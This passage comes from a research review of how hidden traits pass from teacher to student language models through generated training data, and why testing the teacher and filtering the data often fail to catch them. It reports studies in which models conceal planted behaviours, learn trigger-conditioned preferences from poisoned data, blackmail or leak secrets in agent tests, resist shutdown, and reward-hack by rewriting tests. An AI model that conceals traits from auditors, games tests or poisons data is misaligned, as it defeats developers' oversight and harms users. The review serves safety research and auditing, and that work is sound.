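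They then asked teachers and students 50 questions, such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?", under three system prompts that pressed for disclosure to different degrees. The teachers revealed their behavior in 4%, 7% and 22% of answers, and the students in 16%, 40% and 65%, measured at the checkpoint where each student revealed the most. Students seem to have learned about the behavior faster than they learned to conceal it, and in several cases their disclosure rate rose and then fell during training.

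Under the most direct prompt, a control student whose teacher had no planted behavior gave a matching description at most 1.5% of the time for 12 of the 14 behaviors. The rate was 16.5% for the other two, which involve self-promotion and emotional attachment, because models pressed to name a secret goal often invent one of these kinds.

Visible examples do not explain most of this. When the researchers removed every answer that displayed the behavior and trained students on the rest, the students revealed it about as often. One teacher becomes more and more enthusiastic over a long conversation, which a single exchange cannot show. Its students described this tendency in over 80% of answers under the direct prompt, compared with 22.5% for the teacher.

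The 14 behaviors also provide the best available measurement of how transfer varies with how often the teacher displays a behavior. The share of a teacher's answers that displayed its behavior ranged from about 0.01% to over 80%. The logarithm of this share correlated with how often the students revealed the behavior, with coefficients between 0.60 and 0.86 depending on the system prompt. Behaviors that teachers rarely displayed therefore tended to transfer less, even though the students did not learn mainly from the visible examples. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that a behavior displayed often is also more prominent in the teacher's internal activity, and so affects answers that don't display it.

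The study's main weakness is that it measured what the students said about themselves. A student that describes a loyalty to Russia's interests might not act on it. The result was also much weaker in two settings. Llama 8B students, which have a different base model, revealed the behavior in 18% of answers under the direct prompt, less often than the teachers. When the teachers had been trained against confession in a different way, the rate rose only from 0.3% to 7%. Prasanna and colleagues think this training damaged those teachers' knowledge of their own behavior, but stronger concealment could also explain the small rise.

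None of the AuditBench models hides its trait by recognizing tests and behaving well only during them. Prasanna and colleagues write that no existing test model reliably evades audits this way, so nobody has measured what students would learn from such a model.

### Traits that cross model families

In the number experiments, using a student with a different base model from the teacher's usually prevented transfer. This gives much less protection when the teacher writes ordinary prose. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 3 to favor a person, country or religion and to answer briefly. Gemma 3 then answered 52,000 general requests, and the researchers discarded every answer in which a keyword search or a language model found the favored subject or any warmth toward it. They call the transfer that still occurred phantom transfer.

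When asked to name its favorites after training on a random 90% of the remaining answers, GPT-4.1 named Ronald Reagan in 80% of its answers to the relevant questions, Catholicism in 64%, the United Kingdom in 50% and Stalin in 33%. Students trained on answers from an uninstructed Gemma almost never named them. Qwen3-14B (96%) and Llama-3.1-8B (74%) also acquired the preference for Reagan, but Gemma 4 hardly did (6%), so being more closely related to the teacher did not guarantee stronger transfer.

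Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn common associations between turns of phrase and subjects in pretraining, so one model can pick up another's hints. Open-ended requests, such as for a story, leave more room for these hints. In one test, a Gemma student trained on 5,000 answers to open-ended requests named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time when trained on 5,000 answers to moderately open requests. Draganov and colleagues have not identified the hints. When they gave the teacher the preference through a steering vector instead of an instruction, the students mostly acquired less of it, even though the teacher's answers expressed it openly and were unfiltered.

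Whether a trait transfers to a different base model also depends on the kind of trait. Prasanna and colleagues found that a Qwen teacher's favorite animal passed to Llama 70B through filtered text, appearing in 34% of the student's answers, while the more complicated AuditBench behaviors mostly did not transfer between base models.

Asking one of these Gemma teachers about its favorite religion under the generation prompt would have revealed its preference. Draganov and colleagues also trained students to favor Catholicism more when the question mentioned Reagan. All four student models learned this conditional preference to some degree, and direct questions exposed it much less reliably than they exposed an unconditional one. The dataset was designed to teach the condition, which would not happen with an accidental trigger, so the result concerns deliberate poisoning.

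### A trait that turns into a different fault

Testing for the teacher's known fault is not enough if the student develops a different one. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 records of agents at work, with instructions that the agents clear obstacles by force, for example by shutting down another agent's process. Dixit trained Llama 3.3 70B on the records and then tested it in scenarios, originally from Anthropic, where an agent can leak confidential information or commit blackmail.

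| Training data | Responses that leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| A public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless records written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Gemini's aggressive records, with harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Gemini's aggressive records, unfiltered | 24.9% |

The records showed agents interfering with other programs, and the student leaked secrets. Someone who checked the student only for interference would have missed the leaks. Four general safety benchmarks would not have helped either, because all the students scored worse than the original model by broadly similar amounts, apart from one unexplained outlier. Blackmail stayed below 3% in every condition, and the students never schemed in a separate set of tests.

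More than half of the increase in leaking also occurred with the records that were harmless from the start, so the aggressive instructions account for at most about 9 of the 20 points. Even those 9 points may not be subliminal, because the filtered records could differ visibly from the harmless ones. The filter left each record's system prompt unchanged, including its list of available tools, and Gemini's instructions had called for tools that monitor computing resources. Dixit also tested leaking with 1,000 responses to a single prompt, and the datasets might rank differently in another scenario.

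The study still illustrates a problem with judging the student by the teacher's score. A tester can check both models for the same fault, but nobody can yet predict which other faults to check for.

### How far the pattern can be trusted

Evaluations are most likely to miss rules that a model follows only when a rare trigger appears. So far, such rules have transferred weakly through sampled text unrelated to them. Only the French rule has clearly transferred, and it took millions of examples. This is reassuring for a developer who trains on a few thousand answers from another company's model, but less so for pretraining on synthetic data, which uses far larger datasets than any of these experiments.

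The experiments also kept the triggers out of the data, which a real pipeline usually would not do. Millions of everyday conversations would include many with female names. A teacher with the French rule would answer those in French, and the student would learn the rule directly from the answers unless somebody noticed and removed them. A subtler behavior, such as giving slightly worse advice to one kind of user, might go unnoticed.

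### Experiments that would settle the question

None of these studies put its teacher through a full safety suite and kept it only if it passed, although suitable teachers for such an experiment already exist. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with a larger amount of good chat data. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked for answers in a code template. This trigger came from combining bad data with good, not from deliberate planting, and the same could easily happen in a real pipeline.

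*Telling FIBS* (2026) lists seven more candidate models, all published by the UK AI Security Institute. One answers mathematics questions wrongly in English but correctly in Spanish, and all seven deny their behavior when asked about it. They use the same base model as the chess experiment, so researchers could reuse that experiment's training recipe.

A useful experiment would then go roughly like this:

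1. Confirm that the teacher has the trait. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) required AuditBench models to show their behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than the original model. Only 7 of 13 passed. If a teacher fails this check, a clean student means nothing.
2. Give the teacher a full evaluation suite under the generation prompt, with the pass mark fixed in advance and testers who don't know the trait. Discard any teacher that fails.
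3. Have the teacher and a matched model without the trait write data from the same ordinary prompts, and measure how far their next-token probabilities differ.
4. Train students on both datasets, at several sizes up to millions of examples, using sampled text in some runs and probabilities in others.
5. Test the students with and without the trigger, and for faults related to the original one.

Each condition would need many training runs, because even if none of ten students acquired the trait, the 95% upper limit on the share of runs that transfer it would still be 26%. Researchers could also give a series of teachers the same behavior with triggers that range from common to rare. This would measure the effect of rarity directly, whereas the correlation across the AuditBench models is based on 14 behaviors that differ in many other ways.

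A developer could also run a version with no planted trait. It would start with a model that passed its tests before release but later turned out to have a fault, as GPT-5.1 did with calculator hacking, and train students on data the model wrote before anyone found the fault. The evaluation, fault and data would all be real, but only the developer would have access to all three.

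## What developers found in their own training pipelines

In most experiments so far, researchers gave the teacher its trait on purpose. Developers have also traced traits in their own models that nobody planted, which shows that the problem arises in practice. There are only a few such cases, and the companies chose which ones to publish. A real pipeline also changes in many ways from one model to the next, so it is often hard to tell whether a teacher's outputs caused a trait.

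### Which training stages shape Gemini

SFT data matters for the safety of a finished model only if its effects last through the rest of training. After SFT, developers usually apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In June 2026, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind checked how much the stages after SFT had changed Gemini. The team trained the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's own SFT data, then compared them with the released versions, which had gone through every stage.

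The SFT-only and released models scored similarly on tests that included alignment dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task in which the model could cheat instead of writing faster code. The team also compared the models' responses to 50,000 anonymized user prompts. It concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. This surprised the team, which warned against assuming the same of other model families or future Gemini models.

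This comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of SFT, or show whether the prompts or the answers in the SFT data are responsible. If the answers are, it matters which model wrote them.

### Changing the teacher and keeping the prompts

To separate these causes, Google DeepMind compared Gemini's pipeline with that of Olmo 3. The team chose three traits that Gemini 3 Flash has after SFT and Olmo 3 does not, and called them hereditary traits:

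- Date confusion is doubting that the year is really 2026. The test asks for summaries of 800 documents dated 2026.
- Blackmail is measured in a modified version of Anthropic's scenario for agents.
- Negative emotion is distress in the model's replies when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. A language model rates the intensity from 0 to 10.

The team drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and collected four sets of answers to them. One set was the original Olmo answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another. The team then trained a copy of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set, so the four students differed only in the answers they were trained on.

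Date confusion and blackmail persisted in the student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not in the one trained on Olmo's. The students of Kimi and GLM fit the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on a quirk of the Olmo data. Pretraining alone can't explain these traits, because every student would then have shown them.

Olmo 3 may avoid blackmail only because it is too weak to notice the opportunity, and training on its data could have made Gemini 3 Flash less likely to notice it too. The team checked this by reading the students' reasoning. The student trained on Olmo's answers did notice the opportunity slightly less often, but it was also the least likely to use it once it had noticed.

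Students' scores broadly followed their teachers' scores, which gives some support for testing the teacher. But there were only three teachers, and two random rankings of three models would agree one time in six. Every teacher showed more date confusion, a harmless trait, than its student. For blackmail, the dangerous trait, the students scored higher than their teachers, so a developer could not have used a teacher's score as an upper limit on its student's.

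Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo's prompts instead of Gemini's, and changing the teacher made little further difference. The pretrained model also seems to contribute, because Gemini 3 Flash showed much more negative emotion than Olmo after training on the same Olmo data. The developer would not have learned much about the student by testing the teacher for this trait.

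The team counts these results as evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. But preferences have passed from Gemma to GPT-4.1, so different starting weights are weaker evidence than they once seemed. The Gemini answers were also ordinary responses that could mention dates or involve role-play, and a student might learn from that content in the usual way.

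### Replacing answers and deleting them

The team next looked for the examples responsible. It used a language model to find the 734 prompts where the Gemini or Olmo answer mentioned a date, and the 540 where either answer involved roleplay. It then trained four students for each group. The results were the same for date confusion in the date group and for blackmail in the roleplay group.

| Answers to the prompts in the group | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
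|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |
| Olmo | Gemini | Absent |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Present |
| None (prompts deleted) | Olmo | Absent |

Using a different teacher for 5% to 7% of the prompts was enough to add or remove the student's tendency to blackmail, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. A developer who identified the right examples and filtered them out would therefore not have removed the trait.

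A likely reason is that deletion leaves the student with no guidance for those situations, so it falls back on the behavior implied by the remaining answers, which is like Gemini's if Gemini wrote them. A replacement answer shows the student something else to do. Google DeepMind is unsure how the remaining answers carry the trait. They may contain mild versions of it that the filter missed, or the student may infer what kind of assistant would write such answers and take on that assistant's other habits.

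Blackmail was also harder to trace to particular prompts than date confusion. When the team mixed Gemini and Olmo answers at random, date confusion rose steadily with Gemini's share, while a smaller share of Gemini answers seemed enough to produce blackmail. Almost every group of prompts the team tried had some effect on blackmail. One group was 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection of safety prompts, that Gemini or Olmo had refused to answer. Using Gemini's answers for these, less than 1% of the data, increased blackmail, though someone checking those answers for blackmail would have had no reason to object to them. The team thinks that Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to play roles, and that students inherit this inclination.

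The blackmail scores were noisy, and the team calls its results preliminary. It also used Olmo's prompts, because it has not yet swapped teachers on Gemini's own prompts.

### The same pattern in open models

An open replication used about 20,000 prompts, drawn in the same proportions as Olmo 3's SFT data, with teachers and students from different companies. The teacher for blackmail was Gemma 4 31B, which resorts to blackmail in nearly every run of the blackmail scenario. The student, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, was already a finished chat model.

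| What the student trained on | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Gemma's answers, without the roleplay prompts | 26.2% |
| Gemma's answers, with Qwen3.5-9B answering the roleplay prompts | 8.7% |

The roleplay prompts made up 4.2% of the data. As with Gemini, deleting them had no effect and replacing the answers removed most of the increase. The rate for Gemma's unfiltered answers is the average of three training runs, which ranged from 21% to 31%. Unlike the Gemini students, this student blackmailed far less often than its teacher. A student made from the pretrained Qwen3.5-9B almost never blackmailed after training on Gemma's answers, so the result also depends on the student.

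Negative emotion gave a different result from the one at Google. It passed from Gemma 3 27B to the pretrained Qwen3.5-9B, even after every answer with faint distress was removed. A stricter filter, which removed 1,988 examples instead of 1,011, only lowered the student's average distress score from 0.68 to 0.63 on the ten-point scale. These scores are low, and most of the distress was mild, but the student of a Llama teacher scored lower, so the distress was not just an effect of training on a chat model's answers.

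The replication also tested political censorship. Its teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre about 44% of the time. A small Llama student trained on the teacher's data denied them about 35% of the time, compared with 1% for the original Llama. Before training, a language model had filtered out the examples it classified as sensitive in China, which were only four of 20,000. The student therefore learned to deny these facts from answers on other subjects, which may have included politics more generally.

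Adding 660 questions about China, with honest answers from another model, brought the rate down to about 5%. This fix works only for a developer who already knows that the teacher lies about China. Testing the teacher with questions on those subjects would quickly reveal the lying, but a test limited to harmful requests might never include such questions.

### Traits that no particular examples seem to teach

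A trait that survives filtering did not necessarily come from the teacher. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied seven habits of Olmo 3, such as using bold type, leaning liberal on political questions, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from before supervised fine-tuning (SFT), using LoRA on 25,000 examples from its SFT data. They scored every example for how much it seemed to encourage a habit, removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, and trained again.

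Removing examples chosen to reduce a habit was mostly no better than removing the same number at random. About 0.2% of the examples (50) contain "valid" near a word like "feelings," but removing 2,500 examples chosen to reduce this phrasing did not make the student use it less. Deleting all the bold markers from the data did not reduce the share of answers with bold type either. Filtering clearly weakened only the habit of refusing harmful requests.

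The same methods had worked on a planted trait. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and a model trained on the mix gave misaligned answers 18.72% of the time. A language model then picked out 6,000 examples to remove, 5,837 of them harmful, and removing them lowered the rate to zero. Removing 6,000 examples at random lowered it only to 13.94%. So a filter that works against a planted trait may fail against habits a model acquires in ordinary training.

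Rosser and Lee suspect that SFT did not teach most of these habits. Before SFT, Olmo 3 goes through "mid-training" on 100 billion tokens that include instructions and written-out reasoning, so it may already have learned how a typical assistant behaves. SFT would then only need to bring out that behavior, which many kinds of data could do. In support of this, a model trained only on programming problems acquired all the habits except refusal, though some more weakly.

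Their experiment does not rule out the teacher as a cause, because language models wrote the programming answers, which could have carried some of those models' habits. Swapping the teacher on those problems would help settle this, as it did for Gemini. If Rosser and Lee are right, neither a clean teacher nor a clean SFT dataset will remove a bad trait that the student already has from earlier training. Mid-training data can also contain other models' outputs, so a developer would have to trace the trait back another stage.

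The training runs were small, and each habit had only 100 test questions. The students were also much worse assistants than the published Olmo 3, which makes modest changes in a habit hard to measure.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread through several released models. Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. The habit was harmless, but it shows how a developer's tests can miss a trait.

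No evaluation revealed the models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI began to look into GPT-5.1's verbal tics after users complained that it was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the company to include those words. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company was not alarmed by this at the time. It investigated again after users and employees noticed many more mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4.

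An optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On those figures, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. A tester who sampled ordinary traffic would have seen few Nerdy responses, as with the rarely used persona in the earlier sampling example.

OpenAI then compared RL outputs that contained the creature words with outputs on the same tasks that did not. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, creature mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it. Together these measurements are good evidence that training for one persona changed the model's behavior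 outside that persona.

The evidence about reused data is weaker. The company proposes a feedback loop in which RL rewards the habit, the model mentions creatures more often, some of its outputs become SFT data, and the next round of training strengthens the habit. It found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

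This would be expected if GPT-5.5 had learned the habit from earlier models' outputs. But GPT-5.5 started training before the company found the cause, so the faulty reward may still have been in use. The published account omits the number of examples, how many of them an earlier model wrote, and any results from a version of GPT-5.5 trained without them. Training such a version with the same reward would show how much the reused data contributed.

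OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. It was too late to do this for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction against goblins to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool.

If the proposed loop is right, this is the closest public case to a student inheriting a trait from teachers that its developer had tested and released. Unlike the owl preference, this trait could have been found by counting words, though it was hard to know which words to count. A harmful habit, such as slightly overstating how well a task went, could spread the same way and would be much harder to count.

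### Cheating that passes the filter

Developers often filter generated answers by checking whether they succeed at the task. This fails if the model generating them has found a way to pass the check without doing the task. When a model does this to earn a reward, it is called reward hacking. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem by accident in *Countdown-Code*, though their setting was otherwise artificial.

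Their task is a number puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test that checks it. It can edit both, so it can cheat by changing the target or making the test always report success. The researchers can compare the final answer with the original puzzle, so they know exactly which solutions are cheats.

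They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Roughly 1.2% of those, or about 190, were cheats. Nobody had prompted o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did so when it could not find a solution. A tester who checked 300 solutions against the original puzzles would have had about a 97% chance of seeing at least one cheat. A tester who relied on the editable test would have counted all the cheats as successes.

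After SFT on this data, the students almost never cheated. The researchers then applied RL, with the same editable test as the reward, and several students learned to cheat within 100 training steps. After RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of puzzles, but it did not learn to cheat when trained with RL alone. A developer who tested this student right after SFT would have passed it, because the tendency to cheat was too weak to see until RL rewarded it.

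The outcome varied a lot between models. Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated even after training on the same data, and two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time. Two of the eight original models learned to cheat from RL alone, so a model can learn to cheat without a bad teacher. The teacher's examples may still have influenced how models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, while the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned from RL alone, changed the target to a number it could reach.

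The tendency also spread to other programming tasks. A language model judged 38% of the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solutions that passed the visible tests on the HumanEval benchmark to be exploits, up from 3% for the original model. The exploits mostly involved copying expected answers from the tests into the code, a different trick from the one Qwen had learned on the puzzles.

Khalifa and colleagues prevented all this in the model they tried, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by using an exact filter to remove every cheat before training. When they repeated the same RL, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. This is a counterexample to the Gemini results, where deleting the relevant prompts did not help. But the filter needed a perfect way to recognize cheating, which exists for number puzzles but not for most real tasks.

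### Learning to cheat from honest solutions

Even an exact filter can fail if something pushed the teacher toward cheating while it wrote the data. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) had GPT-4o-mini solve programming problems that each came with one incorrect test case. An honest solution fails that test, so the model could pass it only by cheating, which meant adding a special case. They told the model in a system prompt to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time.

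Azarbal and colleagues sampled ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, and used a language model to screen out any remaining cheats. They then searched the results by hand and removed two or three cheats that the model had missed. This left 146 honest solutions, including the reasoning that led to them. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions with the system prompt removed.

The student cheated significantly more often than the original model on new problems of the same kind, even though every solution it had learned from was honest. In fact, it cheated nearly as often as a model trained only on cheats with the system prompt left in. When the researchers kept the system prompt in place and trained on the honest solutions, cheating decreased. (Someone who wanted to teach cheating would also remove the prompt, as one reader pointed out, and that version produced the most cheating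 of all.)

The reasoning passages are the likely cause. Half of them mention the tests, 32% state an intention to pass them, and 20% note that one test is wrong. Some discuss a special case and then reject it. A student that learns to reason about passing the tests in this way may sometimes use the special case instead. The researchers did not train a student on the solutions without the reasoning, which would test this explanation.

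Azarbal and colleagues tried the data on other OpenAI models. It increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In every model, though, removing the system prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. The researchers conclude that subliminal learning cannot be the whole explanation, although it may add to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

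The researchers chose this setup deliberately, and they say it is almost certainly not why current frontier models cheat. But developers commonly generate data under one system prompt and train on it under another, because a special prompt may produce better answers that they want the student to give by default. The difference in prompts may also explain why filtering worked for the number puzzles. o4-mini had no instruction to cheat on those, so its honest solutions probably contained little reasoning about how to cheat. Testing GPT-4o-mini under the generation prompt would have caught the problem before training.

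## What inspection of the data can and cannot find

A developer who doubts a teacher's test results can check the data instead. This works for bad content that is visible in a single example, such as a dangerous instruction or a wrong answer. But harmful effects can also come from the choice of examples or from other data in the same training run, so even a faultless teacher does not guarantee harmless data.

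### Choosing which random numbers to learn from

Data can change a model's preferences even if no model wrote it. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) took 19,990 prompts that ask for more numbers and answered them with numbers drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 999. Llama-3.2-1B named the elephant as its favorite animal 17% of the time before training, and training on all these answers barely changed this rate.

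They then estimated how training on each number would affect the model's preference for elephants. The estimate is the inner product of two gradients, one for predicting the number and one for answering "elephant" instead of another animal. They trained a fresh copy of the model on the same lists but excluded from its loss the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants. This student named elephants 80% of the time. Excluding a random 27% of the numbers had almost no effect, and excluding those that pushed toward elephants lowered the rate to about zero. The same method raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54% but barely changed the rate for polar bears.

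The idea behind the estimate is that each number pushes the model slightly toward elephants or away from them. In the full set these pushes roughly cancel, so removing many numbers that push one way leaves a net push the other way. Long and Paulo call the work preliminary and say they are unsure why it succeeds.

The excluded numbers stayed in the text, so a reader would have seen only random lists. Testing a teacher could not have helped, because there was none. Logit-linear selection had already shown that the choice of examples can introduce a bias, but it started from answers that someone had written.

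An ordinary filter would not select examples this precisely. Long and Paulo took their estimates from a student already trained on the random numbers, and estimates from the original model raised the elephant rate only to between 25% and 28%. The most useful numbers also differed between models, even those trained by the same recipe with different seeds. Still, developers often use one model's scores to choose another's training examples, and if those scores happen to favor a trait, the small effects of many examples could add up.

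### Harmless content with odd effects

In December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can change its behavior on unrelated subjects. They trained GPT-4.1 to give outdated names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) when asked for a bird species. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model took on a broad 19th-century persona, though the effect was much weaker in open-weight models. The training answers were real bird names and contained nothing harmful. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) concludes that attackers could hide harmful effects in data that looks benign.

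Harmless data can also misalign a student model that does not believe the data. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The model gave misaligned responses to 4% of unrelated questions after training on mildly wrong answers, and to over 60% after training on the most absurd ones.

They then ran a test closer to a routine update, in which each dataset changed a single fact from recent news. The models learned to state the false version, but a probe of their internal activations showed that some still represented the true version as more credible. Those models were the most misaligned. Across the facts, the correlation between remaining belief in the true version and misalignment was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another.

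Content filters flagged almost none of the false-fact data. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any dataset, and GPT-4o, asked to judge harm, flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged 76% to 99% of each dataset of openly harmful medical or financial advice, so they work on the kind of content they are meant to catch.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a model cannot tell a true update from a false statement if it lacks the newer information. An honest teacher with newer knowledge than its student might therefore cause the same problem. This is still a conjecture, because the disbelieved statements in their main experiments were false.

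### How well readers predict the effect

Besides looking for bad content, a reviewer could try to predict what a model would learn from the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built a large collection of datasets for testing such predictions. They chose eight behaviors, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and acting distressed, and searched for ordinary-looking data that would produce them.

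Their evolutionary search began with short descriptions of datasets. A language model wrote about 150 examples from each description, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on them. They scored each description by how often the student showed the behavior, how natural the data looked, and how poorly other models guessed the effect. The language model then made small edits to the highest-scoring descriptions, and the cycle repeated.

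They also used RL to train a model to rewrite answers from a real SFT dataset, with a higher reward for answers that would make the behavior more likely if used as training data. They generated more candidates with phantom transfer and logit-linear selection. In total, they produced 9,119 datasets, and for 6,575 of them the effect held up when a stronger judge not used in the search scored the students' responses. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism by apologizing repeatedly.

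Twenty-one machine-learning researchers then read examples from 64 of the datasets. For each dataset they saw, they picked one of the eight behaviors as its likely effect. Many datasets produced several of the behaviors, so Ye and colleagues scored the answers in two ways.

| What counts as correct | Chance | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the behavior the search aimed for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |
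| Any behavior the dataset produces | 50% | 63% | 86% |

The researchers scored 63%, but they would probably have done slightly better by answering every time that the dataset made models resist shutdown, since about 67% of these datasets did. That answer also accounts for most of the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores.

In the whole collection, three GPT-5.6 models all failed to pick the intended behavior for 20% of the datasets, though they sometimes named another behavior that the data did produce. The effects of ordinary data should be easier to predict, because the evolutionary search favored datasets whose effects models could not guess. Many of the effects were also small, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. But the effects were not limited to one small model, since 72% of the 6,575 datasets raised the intended behavior in all five other models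 that Ye and colleagues trained.

Ye and colleagues also mention an unplanned case in which training Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills made the model more dishonest. The effect was discovered after deployment, and the data had looked like ordinary post-training data unrelated to honesty.

The readers in Ye and colleagues' study knew that each dataset had an effect and only had to identify it. A developer usually has to decide whether a dataset will have any effect at all. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 5,000 questions, each about whether a particular dataset would increase a fault such as deception or sycophancy in a particular model. GPT-5.6 Sol's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases where the fault increased and cases where it did not, was 48.8%, no better than chance.

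A forecaster trained for the task did better. A GPT-5 agent searches the dataset and reports any corrupting patterns. A model then rates how strongly the data pushes toward the named fault and how broadly it pushes toward misbehavior. A logistic regression combines these ratings with the fault's frequency in earlier training runs and its rate in the model being trained, measured before training. On new datasets and models stronger than those it had learned from, the forecaster reached a balanced accuracy of 69.7%. Given one case where the fault increased and one where it did not, it assigns a higher probability of an increase to the first about 80% of the time.

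The fault increased in about 22% of the test cases. Suppose the forecaster is right 69.7% of the time both when the fault will increase and when it won't. When it predicted no increase, the chance of one would still be about 11%, and about six in ten of the increases it predicted would not occur. Forecasts this accurate could help a developer decide which datasets to examine further, but they are too weak to certify a dataset as safe. The developer must also name the fault in advance.

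Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to delete suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. On multiple-choice tests, models trained on the filtered data often did better than models trained on the unfiltered data. In open-ended audits of GPT-4.1, the improvement was within the margin of error. A developer may not know what to remove even when a forecast is correct, since deleting Gemini's roleplay answers had not removed its student's tendency to blackmail.

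### Clean data that activates bad data

Developers often assume that mixing a suspect dataset with clean data makes it safer. Clarke and colleagues, in work from the Anthropic Fellows Program, found that it can do the reverse. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. Their "poisoned" examples come from a source chosen to pass on a trait, and all contain the same trigger. Their main experiment went as follows:

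1. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that began with the name Michael. The lists contained no German.
2. They trained a student on these lists alone. It never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.
3. They had Qwen3-8B, without the German instruction, write 100,000 lists for prompts with other names or no name.
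4. They trained a new student on all 105,000 lists. It answered in German 72.0% of the time when an ordinary question mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

The longer training did not cause the German answers. A student trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as the largest mixture required, still gave none, and one trained on twenty times as many poisoned lists answered in German at most 4.0% of the time. When the researchers held the total at 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the data poisoned and fell to zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

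Clarke and colleagues explain this with a ridge regression, which fits coefficients to data while penalizing large ones. The model has one input for the task of continuing numbers and another for the name Michael. Every poisoned example has both, so either could account for the trait. They assume the task input is much larger, so a small coefficient on it is enough, and the penalty favors attributing the trait to the task. The trait then does not appear in ordinary chat, which may mention Michael but doesn't involve continuing numbers. Adding clean examples, which contain the task without the trait, rules out the task as the explanation, so the regression attributes the trait to the name.

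The share of the teacher's trait that the student shows on chat prompts with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

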